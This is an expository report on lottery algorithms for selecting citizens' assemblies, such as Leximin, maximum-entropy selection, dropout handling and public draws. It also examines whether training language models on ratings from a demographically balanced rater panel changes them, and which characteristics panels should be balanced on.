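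The Bundestag grouped towns by state and size and drew 84 of them. Within each group, a town's chance of being drawn was proportional to its population, and every town drawn was due the same number of letters to residents. Wawern, with 280 residents, and Bad Hönningen, with 5,974, were each due 217 letters. Bad Hönningen was about 21 times as likely to be drawn, but a resident of Wawern was about 21 times as likely to get a letter once the town had been drawn, so residents of both towns started with the same chance of getting one.

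However, many towns are reluctant to release the addresses of more than about 10% of their residents, as Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) report in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*. Wawern could then receive only 28 letters, so it would have to be drawn nearly eight times as often to keep its residents' chances the same. Gölz and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes this adjustment. It works from the smallest town to the largest and tries to give each an equal share of the letters. If a town's limit is below that share, it gets fewer letters and a higher chance of being drawn, and the remaining letters go to larger towns. Under mild assumptions, the algorithm needs at most two more towns than the fewest that could work.

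### Why quotas and equal chances conflict

Suppose six graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, which must have two of each. Both non-graduates are certain to be chosen, while each graduate has a one in three chance. Without the quotas, everyone would have a one in two chance. No algorithm can make the chances equal under these quotas, because they leave two seats for the six graduates.

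With only one characteristic, organisers can simply draw at random within each group. With several, the quotas interact, and different lotteries can satisfy them while giving the same person very different chances. Suppose a panel of two must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one vegetarian and one meat-eater. The pool has eight members:

- four vegetarian graduates
- two meat-eating non-graduates
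- one meat-eating graduate
- one vegetarian non-graduate

A vegetarian graduate can serve only with a meat-eating non-graduate, which allows eight possible panels. The meat-eating graduate and the vegetarian non-graduate can serve only with each other, which makes a ninth. The organisers still have to decide what chance each of the nine has of being chosen.

Older algorithms did not control each person's chance of selection. They added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. One of them was Legacy, which the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs such lotteries, had used for its assemblies. Flanigan and colleagues tested Legacy on ten real pools and found that in nine of them it gave at least one person almost no chance. In one pool of 250 people with 20 seats to fill, an equal chance would have been 8%, but the person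 least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.17%.

The people least likely to be selected from the pool tended to have many characteristics that were overrepresented in it. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but not by enough to offset the lowest chance of selection, which was typically less than a hundredth of the average. To offset that, a person would have to be more than 100 times as likely as the average person to accept an invitation, which is impossible when 2 to 5% of people accept.

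### Leximin: raising the lowest chance

Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement called Leximin. It makes the lowest selection probability in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. In the pool of eight, let p be the chance that the panel includes a vegetarian graduate. The four vegetarian graduates share this chance, so each has p/4, while the meat-eating graduate and the vegetarian non-graduate each have 1 − p. The lowest chance is highest when p/4 = 1 − p, so p is 80% and these six people each have a 20% chance. Leximin splits the remaining 80% evenly between the two meat-eating non-graduates, who get 40% each.

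A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so Leximin builds up a short list:

1. Find a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. Calculate how likely each should be to make the chances as fair as possible, using only those panels.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer still, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new panel would help, then draw one panel from the list with the calculated probabilities.

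On the ten real pools, the lowest chance under Leximin was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance, with a median of 49%. In the pool of 250 people, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.17% under Legacy to 4% under Leximin. Many people benefited, since in the median pool 46% of members had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels, and the Bundestag used the method of Flanigan and colleagues for its nutrition assembly.

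### Maximum entropy: every valid panel equally likely

An alternative is to make every valid panel equally likely. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) calls this maximum-entropy selection, because entropy measures how unpredictable a lottery is and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

One method, which statisticians call rejection sampling, is to draw the right number of people at random from the pool and check whether they meet the quotas. If they don't, everyone is put back and the draw is repeated. The pool of eight contains 28 possible pairs, of which nine are valid, so it would take about three attempts on average. Because every pair is equally likely to be drawn, every valid pair is equally likely to be accepted.

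With a real pool and 20 or 30 quotas, this would take far too long. De Azevedo and Gölz's algorithm gets the same result by counting. It goes through the pool one person at a time and calculates the share of the remaining valid panels that include that person. In the example, two of the nine valid panels include the first vegetarian graduate, so the algorithm selects that person with probability 2/9, then moves on to the next person and counts again. When there are too many quotas to count the panels that meet them all, it counts the panels that meet some of them and uses rejection sampling for the others. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. The other eight cases all had quotas on at least eight characteristics.

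Equally likely panels do not give people equal chances. In the pool of eight, the meat-eating graduate and the vegetarian non-graduate appear on only one of the nine panels, so each has an 11% chance, compared with 20% under Leximin. Real pools show the same weakness. De Azevedo and Gölz compared the algorithms on 47 of them:

| | Leximin | Maximum entropy | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance in the pool, average | 8.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
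| Lowest chance in the pool, median | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Highest chance in the pool, average | 97.5% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Inequality of chances (Gini coefficient; 0 is equal) | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.505 |

Maximum-entropy selection tends to produce more variety within a panel than Leximin does. In the example, Leximin needs only five of the nine possible panels, each with a 20% chance. It could pair two of the vegetarian graduates with one meat-eating non-graduate and two with the other, so some people who could have served together never would. In 39 real pools, a standardised score for the number of different combinations of characteristics on a panel averaged 0.914 with maximum entropy and 0.823 with Leximin.

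De Azevedo and Gölz also removed the quotas for one characteristic at a time and checked how often the panels still met them. Leximin's panels were less likely to do so, and for many characteristics none of the panels on its list did. This matters because no set of quotas covers everything that could affect a discussion. The difference may be smaller for simple combinations of characteristics, such as young women. In the one pool where Flanigan and colleagues checked these combinations, Leximin and Legacy represented them about equally well.

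Organisers can get both fair chances and variety from a combined version, which takes the chances that Leximin calculates and spreads them over as many panels as possible. In the example, the eight panels with a vegetarian graduate would each have a 10% chance and the ninth would have 20%. The combined version scored 0.910 for variety, so Leximin's low score comes from its short list of panels rather than its fairer chances. For organisers who want to exclude nobody, this looks like the best of the options. But it is slow, and produced results for only 48 of the 86 pools. In some of those, it ran out of time before it had fully matched Leximin's chances.

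### Equal chances for the whole population

Leximin and maximum-entropy selection start from the pool. But fairness may not require equal chances within the pool, because some people were much less likely to join it. Suppose the six graduates and two non-graduates joined after letters went to 200 graduates and 200 non-graduates. A graduate who got a letter had a 3% chance of joining the pool and then a one in three chance of a seat, or 1% overall. A non-graduate had a 1% chance of joining and was then certain of a seat, which is also 1%. The quotas therefore gave everyone who got a letter the same chance of a seat, even though chances within the pool were unequal.

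Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, extended this idea to many characteristics. Suppose organisers send r letters to a population of n people to fill k seats, and person i would join the pool with probability qᵢ if invited. The algorithm gives each pool member a chance proportional to 1/qᵢ, which works out at about k/(qᵢ × r). Person i's overall chance is then:

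(r/n) × qᵢ × k/(qᵢ × r) = k/n

Here r/n is the chance of getting a letter. The qᵢ cancels out, so everyone in the population has about the same chance of being chosen, however reluctant they are to take part.

The researchers tried this on Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 assembly with 110 members. Letters to 30,000 households reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) joined the pool. A pool member with a 2.9% chance of joining would get a 6.3% chance of a seat. The pool member least likely to join had an estimated 0.78% chance of joining and would get about a 23.5% chance of a seat.

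Organisers can't observe these probabilities, because they know nothing about the people who ignored the letter. The researchers estimated them by comparing the pool with 1,915 people from a general social survey. Their model multiplies a baseline probability by a factor for each characteristic, such as education, age or region, as if each could independently give someone a reason to decline. Highly educated people had the highest estimated rates of joining, followed by older people. In a simulated population of 60 million, everyone's overall chance was close to equal, whereas the Sortition Foundation's older algorithm gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times as much.

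That simulation took the estimated probabilities as true, so it could not test the assumptions behind them:

- Everyone has at least some chance of accepting.
- People with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to accept.
- The comparison survey is representative.
- The organisers send enough letters to reach reluctant groups.

Weighting relies on the same kind of assumption as the second one, which can fail here in the same way.

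The last assumption failed in Climate Assembly UK. Only four pool members said they were not at all concerned about climate change, too few to fill the 6.5 seats that matched the group's share of the population, and the researchers left this characteristic out of their main analysis. A year later, Flanigan and colleagues described the assumptions of this approach as incompatible with current practice. An AI company that drew its panel from a recruitment platform would face a harder problem, since it would also have to estimate how likely each kind of person was to join the platform.

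### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers usually report their own characteristics, and quotas give some of them a reason to lie. If one of the six graduates claims to be a non-graduate, three people compete for the two non-graduate seats. The liar's chance of selection doubles from one in three to two in three, and each real non-graduate's falls from certainty to two in three. The panel would appear to meet its quotas, but on average real non-graduates would fill only 1.33 of the two seats.

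Lying can increase a person's chance of selection much more under Leximin than under maximum-entropy selection. Suppose the pool for the panel of two has 1,000 vegetarian graduates, 100 meat-eating graduates and 100 vegetarian non-graduates, and another vegetarian graduate falsely registers as a meat-eating non-graduate. If this person had answered honestly, they would have had no chance, because no one in the pool could have served with a vegetarian graduate. Now the 1,000 honest vegetarian graduates can serve, but only with the liar. To give them the same chance as the other honest people in the pool, Leximin has to choose the liar 91% of the time. Maximum-entropy selection would choose the liar 9% of the time, because the liar is on 1,000 of the 11,000 valid panels.

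De Azevedo and Gölz cite a proof that, as the pool grows, people who lie can raise their chances of selection under Leximin by almost 100 percentage points. They prove that, under the same assumptions, maximum-entropy selection limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can. Another algorithm, Goldilocks, avoids both very high and very low chances. It also limits the gains from lying, but its guarantee depends on stronger assumptions. None of these algorithms can detect a lie. Organisers can check age against a population register, but diet and attitudes are much harder to verify.

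### Drawing in public

An algorithm that few people understand could hide favouritism. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines picked the three digits live. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 140 knew their chance of being selected was 14%.

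The Bundestag used the same format, and its president drew panel 187. To choose towns, it committed on the afternoon of 25 April 2023 to using random numbers that a public generator in the United States would publish two hours later. This meant officials could not predict the result or quietly repeat the draw until they liked it. A public draw lets volunteers check their own chances on the list of panels, but it does not prove that the list was fair.

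This format suits Leximin, which needs relatively few panels. Maximum-entropy selection spreads probability over far more panels, so a printed list can only be a sample of them. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate that, with 99% confidence, nobody's chance of selection would differ from the intended chance by more than about 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 panels, the same formula gives a limit of about 8 points, which is more than many people's entire chance of a seat.

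### When chosen people drop out

The Bundestag drew 160 panel members in July 2023, but only 113 voted on the final recommendations the following January, according to the Bundestag's evaluation. Some of the others may have missed only that session. Losses this large can still undo much of a panel's balancing, because some groups drop out more than others. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) used data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with the least education or less permanent housing.

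If people withdrew, the Bundestag planned to replace them with others who kept the panel within its criteria. But many people drop out just before an assembly begins or fail to turn up on the first day, when it is too late to recruit anyone. Some organisers therefore select a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others choose extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out.

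Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each panel member is to drop out. Their algorithm simulates many possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assemblies, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, while using fewer alternates.

This method is not designed to give volunteers equal chances. If one set of alternates is best, the algorithm always picks it, so some people are certain to be chosen and others have no chance. The method also assumes that people drop out independently, although bad weather could keep many of them away at once. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) instead selects a panel that can withstand dropouts from the start, while keeping every volunteer's chance between limits set by the organisers. Stricter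 limits made the panels miss their quotas by more, roughly in proportion. Preparing for the worst also had a downside, and overestimating how badly dropouts might affect the panel tended to do more damage than underestimating it.

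## Does training on a balanced panel change a model?

The kind of lottery that selects members of a citizens' assembly can also select the people whose ratings train a model. Sana and colleagues tried this with the raters of PRISM, the dataset that links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The balanced panel produced their highest-ranked model, but there are good reasons to doubt that balance was the cause.

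### Two ways to use the lottery

The pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants who had supplied usable comparisons, and the target population was American adults. The researchers set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each within 10% of the national share. A group that makes up 20% of adults, for example, had to fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. The Leximin algorithm gave each rater a chance of being on it. The researchers used those chances in two ways:

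- **Hard Panel:** they drew one panel and trained a model only on its 145 members' comparisons.
- **Soft Panel:** they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection, so someone with a 20% chance counted twice as much as someone with a 10% chance.

A PRISM participant who gives four answers different scores has ranked six pairs, so one prompt can produce several comparisons. People who held longer conversations therefore tended to supply more pairs. Quotas balance the number of people in each group but not the number of pairs they supply, so both methods average the loss over each rater's own pairs.

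The two methods are closely related. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss, πᵢ their chance of selection and k the number of seats. The hard loss is the sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members, divided by k. The soft loss is Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ, summed over the whole pool. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, the hard loss equals the soft loss:

1. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, so the average hard loss is Σ πᵢLᵢ / k.
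2. Every panel has k members, so the chances of selection add up to k.
3. Replacing k with Σ πᵢ gives Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ, which is the soft loss.

Suppose a panel of two always includes rater A, plus either B or C with equal probability, and the losses for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The hard loss is 0.5 if the lottery picks B and 0.7 if it picks C, so it averages 0.6. The soft loss is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2, which is also 0.6. The proof needs the per-rater averages because, if every pair counted equally, the divisor would change from panel to panel and the first step would fail.

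### How the models ranked

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For comparison, they trained one version on unweighted ratings from all the raters and another on ratings from PRISM's own balanced sample of Americans.

The test was a 75-clause constitution that came from a consultation with about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in total. It then ranked the models' answers from best to worst, five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

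| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Times through the data | Average number of rivals beaten (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time and the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel's model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample was largest at 8 billion parameters.

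### Was it the balance?

The proof makes the Hard Panel's lead puzzling. Soft weighting gives the pool the same mix of ages, religions and so on as the average hard panel, so balance on the quota characteristics does not readily explain why the Hard Panel did so much better. Balance could still have contributed, because averaging the losses is not the same as averaging the trained models. A model might learn more clearly from one panel's tastes than from a blend of many panels' tastes, but there are simpler explanations.

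One possible explanation is repetition. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice or the Hard Panel's pairs about 20 times. The smaller a model's dataset, the more often each pair was repeated and the higher the model ranked. Repetition could matter a lot because the models started as base models, which have had no training in holding a conversation. After 20 passes, a model may just have become better at answering questions, and a judge would probably prefer its answers whatever the clause.

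Sana and colleagues partly tested this. During training, the parameters of the Hard Panel's model had moved about 17% further than those of the Soft Panel's. They then retrained the Hard Panel and US sample models with fewer updates, so that all the models moved about equally far. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample shrank only from 0.34 rivals to 0.32. This makes it unlikely that the Hard Panel did better just because its model changed more. But the retrained Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times, compared with twice for the Soft Panel's, and two models can move the same distance while learning different things.

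The result could also be luck, since the researchers drew only one panel for the main experiment. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another panel or another training run. Even two panels that meet identical quotas could differ in how reliable their members are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographics and other traits predicted which PRISM raters would be inconsistent, and found no effect large enough to be useful.

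Calling the winning panel American is also odd, because only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group and 27 of the others were in the British one. The panel matched the United States on seven characteristics but not on nationality, yet its model beat the one trained on PRISM's actual US sample. If living in a country shapes what people want from a model, the mismatch in nationality should have been a disadvantage. Perhaps the extra quotas, such as those for religion and education, made up for it, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of repetition.

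The fairest comparison is between the Soft Panel and the unweighted model, which used the same pairs the same number of times. The Soft Panel had a small advantage, with a win rate of 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). However, the paper describes averaging by rater only for the two lottery methods, so the Soft Panel may have gained from giving less influence to raters with many pairs rather than from matching the census.

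*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the study, adds other panel sizes and weighting functions, and a second dataset. It describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where choosing a single panel meant discarding much better data.

### An experiment that would settle it

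A better test would use many panels and a control group. Researchers could draw 20 balanced panels of 145 people and, from the same pool, 20 random groups of the same size without quotas. They would train one model on each, with the same number of pairs and updates and the same averaging by rater. If balance helps, the panels' models should score higher on average, by more than chance variation between groups would produce. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers could also train a model 20 times over on a random tenth of the Soft Panel's pairs.

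The number of panels needed would depend on the smallest effect the researchers wanted to detect. Suppose win rates typically varied by 5 percentage points from one group to the next. With 20 groups of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6 points. A 10-point advantage would be obvious, but detecting a 2-point advantage like the Soft Panel's would take about 100 groups of each kind. Using the 1-billion-parameter model would keep the cost down. The judges should include people from the target population, because GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and marked the answers.

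### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained a separate model on each group's feedback, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. They used equal amounts of feedback from the two groups in each pair and repeated the training with seven starting models.

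The differences were statistically significant but small, between 3 and 5 percentage points. Women's feedback produced less toxic answers than men's. Feedback from liberals produced answers that scored higher for emotional awareness than feedback from conservatives, and so did feedback from White participants compared with Black participants. All seven starting models learned from the same people, so similar results across the models don't show that another sample of women and men would differ in the same way. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so they might disagree with GPT-4o-mini about which trained model was better.

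How the researchers combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Participants disagreed in about 85% of cases. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for a majority vote and 4 when the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts. Having more data can't fully explain this, because averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity by 23 points and picking one at random reduced it by 15, although both methods leave a single rating per answer. A company could therefore recruit a balanced panel and then lose much of the benefit by taking majority votes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) likewise found, in a preliminary test with PRISM data and simulated raters, that a jury's make-up and voting rule could both substantially change the outcome, particularly when jurors' preferences varied.

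Training reward models on raters from a single country did not consistently improve their predictions for that country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues retrained reward models on PRISM raters from one country at a time, for seven countries including Chile, Israel and South Africa, and tested how often each model predicted the choices of other raters from the same country. With an older starting model, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, although it fell for South Africa. With a newer one, it hardly changed (62.6% to 62.9%). They did not train a comparison model on the same number of raters from other countries, so some of the gain may come from learning how PRISM participants generally rate answers.

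Oh and colleagues included the kind of control that the lottery study needed. Their method discards pairs that the original reward model predicts confidently, which left about 58% of the data and gave an average accuracy of 63.7%. Keeping the same number of pairs at random gave only 60.3%. This is good evidence that the improvement came from how they chose the pairs and not from the smaller dataset.

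### When the answers are too alike

A panel can pass on its values to a model only if the answers it compares express different values. If all four answers to a question about abortion are neutral, a rater who wants one that takes a side can only choose the best-written neutral one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, relabelled PRISM's answers with a language model that always chose whichever answer better fitted one set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, as if all the raters wanted the same thing. Models trained on these choices beat the originals on those values only about half the time, roughly the rate expected if training had no effect. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values. When they trained on those instead, the win rates rose to between 70% and 90%.

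This makes it harder to attribute the Hard Panel's lead to its members' values, because Sana and colleagues trained on PRISM's original answers. If raters who shared one outlook could barely teach it to a model through those answers, a mixed panel would probably struggle too. This may also help explain why some earlier experiments, which trained models on survey questions with clearly opposed answers, found much larger effects.

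Preference training may also come too late to change much. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through preference training on two popular datasets, one of them Anthropic's. The models' positions on topics such as abortion hardly moved during preference training. With data like these, the people who write the example answers may have more influence than the people who rate answers.

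Meta used its more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues did not test how changing the mix of raters would change a model. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on the Indian and Brazilian raters' choices, then compared each model's answers to everyday dilemmas with a cultural profile of the country, based on an international survey of managers. The Indian data moved the model moderately closer to India's profile, but the Brazilian data, with over 32,000 pairs, did not move it closer to Brazil's.

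Agarwal and colleagues had more success with data based on nationally representative surveys. They took 100 people per country, balanced on sex, age and education, and had language models turn each person's survey answers into preferred and rejected replies. Training on about 18,000 of these pairs reduced the model's average distance from India's profile by 27.7%, and the improvement was significant in all five countries tested, including Brazil. When 37 people in India compared the two kinds of trained model, they judged the survey-based one more typical of Indian values 62% of the time. In Brazil the split was 52 to 48, which could easily be chance.

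The survey-based pairs had a built-in advantage because the language models that wrote them had instructions to take sides and avoid neutrality. That makes a person's values easy to learn, but it could also teach a model to give verdicts on abortion in countries where most people would prefer a neutral answer. The resulting models also differed much less than the countries they represented, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, so part of each country's improvement may come from a change that all the models shared. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30%, so DPO itself causes some of the loss, however carefully researchers choose the people.

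## Which characteristics should a panel be balanced on?

Quotas and weights balance a panel only on the characteristics someone chose, and the panel can be badly skewed on everything else. Sana and colleagues chose seven characteristics for their panel of raters, including religion and marital status but not political party or attitude to AI. Organisers can't include every characteristic, because each extra quota makes it harder to find a panel that meets them all.

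### What makes a characteristic useful

Suppose a characteristic divides people into two groups, and one group is too large in the pool. The error this causes in the pool's overall opinion is:

error = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × (its support − the other group's support)

If graduates are 70% of the pool but 35% of the population, and their support for a neutral answer on abortion is 20 points higher than everyone else's, the pool overstates support by 7 points (0.35 × 20). Balancing the panel on education would remove that error. If the two groups' support differed by only one point, balancing would remove about a third of a point. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) set the same two conditions for weighting: the characteristic must be related both to who responds and to what they answer.

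They conclude that a characteristic's link with people's answers matters more than its link with who takes part. Balancing on a characteristic that predicts opinions also reduces the effect of chance, even if the pool is already balanced. Suppose 90% of one half of the population supports a rule and 10% of the other half does. The estimate of overall support has a standard error of 5 percentage points with a random panel of 100, but 3 points with a panel of 50 people drawn at random from each half. Balancing on a characteristic that predicts only who takes part doesn't reduce the effect of chance, and weighting on it makes the result less precise without making it less biased.

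To balance a panel on a characteristic, organisers must also know how common each group is in the population, and people must report their own group truthfully. Many good predictors fail the first condition. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) cites research showing that some people decline invitations to assemblies because they avoid public meetings, feel they have no political influence, or doubt that the assembly will change anything. Censuses do not record how many people fall into each of these groups.

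The table applies the four conditions to a national panel on AI. Its entries are rough judgements because there is little direct evidence for questions about how models should behave.

| Characteristic | Predicts taking part? | Predicts opinions? | Population figures | Can organisers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Often | Census | Yes |
| Gender | Depends on the pool | Sometimes | Census | Usually |
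| Education | Strongly | Sometimes | Census | With certificates |
| Region | Somewhat | Sometimes | Census | Yes |
| Ethnicity | Often | On some topics | Census in some countries | No |
| Religion | Unclear | Strongly on abortion | Census or surveys | No |
| Party | Often | Strongly on political topics | Elections and surveys | Rarely |
| Income | Often | Unclear | Surveys | Rarely |
| Disability | Often | On some topics | Depends on the definition | Rarely |
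| AI use | Strongly in online pools | Probably | Surveys, soon out of date | Rarely |
| Attitude to AI | Strongly | Probably strongly | Surveys | No |

Age and education are good characteristics to balance on for almost any panel. Religion and party affiliation seem more useful for a question about abortion, but organisers usually have to rely on what people report. Demographic traits in general are weak predictors of how one person will rate an answer, though they can still shift a group's average rating.

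Some characteristics deserve a quota even if they predict opinions poorly. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) calculates that without balancing on gender, about 15% of random panels for Ireland's citizens' assembly would have had at most 45 women among the 99 ordinary members. Many people would distrust such a panel whatever it decided, and a gender quota is easy to meet. Disabled people may also be worth including because they can notice harms that other raters would miss.

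### What organisers have chosen

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults in 2023 and balanced the sample on age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it on race because the survey company they used to find participants did not track race.

They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because unscreened pilots had produced poor data. They expected this to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if about the same share were familiar with generative AI, the screen excluded roughly two in five adults. In effect, the panel had a quota of zero for people unfamiliar with the technology, who may well have wanted different things from it.

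Sana and colleagues also aimed to represent American adults, but only two of their seven characteristics, age and gender, were on Anthropic's list. The available data influenced both choices. Sana and colleagues could use only what PRISM's participants had reported, and they took their religious targets from a Pew survey instead of census data. They set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so those people had no guaranteed seats.

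Categories can also mean different things in different countries. Many members of that panel lived outside the United States, but they filled quotas based on American ethnic groups. A Black rater in London and one in Atlanta would count towards the same quota, although their experiences and politics may differ.

### The case for balancing on attitudes

Demographic quotas can leave a panel politically unbalanced. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* (2024) finds that the climate assembly in Herefordshire, England, had significantly fewer Conservatives than expected from the politics of the county as a whole. Some organisers therefore add a quota for opinions on the assembly's topic.

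Climate Assembly UK balanced its members on six demographic characteristics and on how concerned they were about climate change. The table shows how many of the 110 people selected came from each group, and how many seats the group would have had in proportion to its size.

| Concern about climate change | Share of UK population | Proportional seats | Members selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
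| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |

A panel balanced only on demographics would probably have contained even fewer unconcerned people, because they have less reason to spend several weekends discussing the climate. Panels on AI have a similar problem with attracting too many enthusiasts. Suppose 30% of the public is optimistic about AI but 60% of a pool is, and optimists are 25 points more likely to want models to give verdicts on moral questions. Support for verdicts would then be 7.5 points higher in the pool than among the public. Quotas for age and education would correct only the part of this gap that comes from differences in age and education.

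There is some evidence that taking account of attitudes helps. Pew Research Center compared nine opt-in samples, and the one with the lowest average bias had weights that took account of party, ideology, voter registration and internet use. That sample also used a more complex weighting method, but Pew's later tests found that the choice of characteristics matters more than the method. Maurer and colleagues also found that raters' attitudes strongly affected how they judged harmful language, although the pattern varied between datasets.

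### The case against

The first difficulty is finding enough people. Climate Assembly UK had only four people in its pool who were not at all concerned about climate change, so it filled the remaining places with people who were not very concerned. A smaller British climate jury did the same. *Details of jury recruitment* reports that nobody who was "not at all concerned" volunteered, and that one of the "not very" concerned people dropped out before the start. This keeps some doubters on the panel, but they may accept policies that a committed sceptic would reject. The few sceptics who volunteer may also be unusual, since most people who don't care about a subject don't give up their weekends for it.

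Attitude quotas also give people a reason to lie. Three of those four people got seats, compared with about 6% of the whole pool, so ticking "not at all concerned" seems to have made a person about 12 times as likely as average to be chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia point out in *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) that organisers have no outside record to check a belief against. An activist who guessed which answer was rare could give it to improve their chances of a seat.

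The quota depends on the wording of the question, too. Kenny et al. (2025) reviewed climate questions from more than 315 surveys and found that the questions measured many different things. They recommend that researchers state clearly which one they mean. "Concern about AI" is at least as vague. A programmer might use AI all day, worry that it will take her job and still not want governments to regulate it. She could count as an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which question the organisers asked.

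Finally, balancing on opinions can be circular. YouGov quotes Pew's observation that surveys normally set out to measure party and ideology. If a company chose its panel using people's answers to the abortion question, the panel's first vote would only repeat the result of the poll that supplied the quotas.

This objection is much weaker for a citizens' assembly. Its members are supposed to learn and argue, so it makes sense for them to start from roughly the same range of opinions as the public. For raters, a broader question, such as how concerned they are about AI in general, is safer because it can correct for enthusiasm without fixing the result in advance. Organisers would need a good national survey to set the quota, and should keep the range wide because attitudes can change quickly.

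### When separate quotas miss combinations

Suppose a panel of four must be half women and half graduates. Two graduate women and two non-graduate men would meet both quotas, but the panel would have no graduate men or non-graduate women.

Whether this distorts the result depends on how the characteristics affect opinion. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and 40% of non-graduate men support a rule. If being a woman adds 10 points and being a graduate adds another 10, support is 60% among graduate women and 50% in the other two groups. Support among people like the four panel members would then average 50%, the same as in the whole population. The missing combinations don't distort the result because each characteristic has the same effect on everyone.

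Now suppose 70% of graduate women and non-graduate men support the rule, but only 30% of graduate men and non-graduate women do. The population is still evenly divided, but people like the panel members would average 70% support, so the result is 20 points too high even though the panel meets both quotas exactly.

Setting a quota for every combination of characteristics is impractical because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Seven characteristics with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, and a panel of 145 people could include fewer than 1% of them. Spada and Peixoto give a smaller example with gender and four other characteristics that each have five equal categories. A panel would need 1,250 people to include one from every combination, whereas the median assembly in the OECD's database has 40. If one of those four characteristics included a minority of 10% of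 the population, the panel would need 2,500 people, and with a minority of 1% it would need 25,000.

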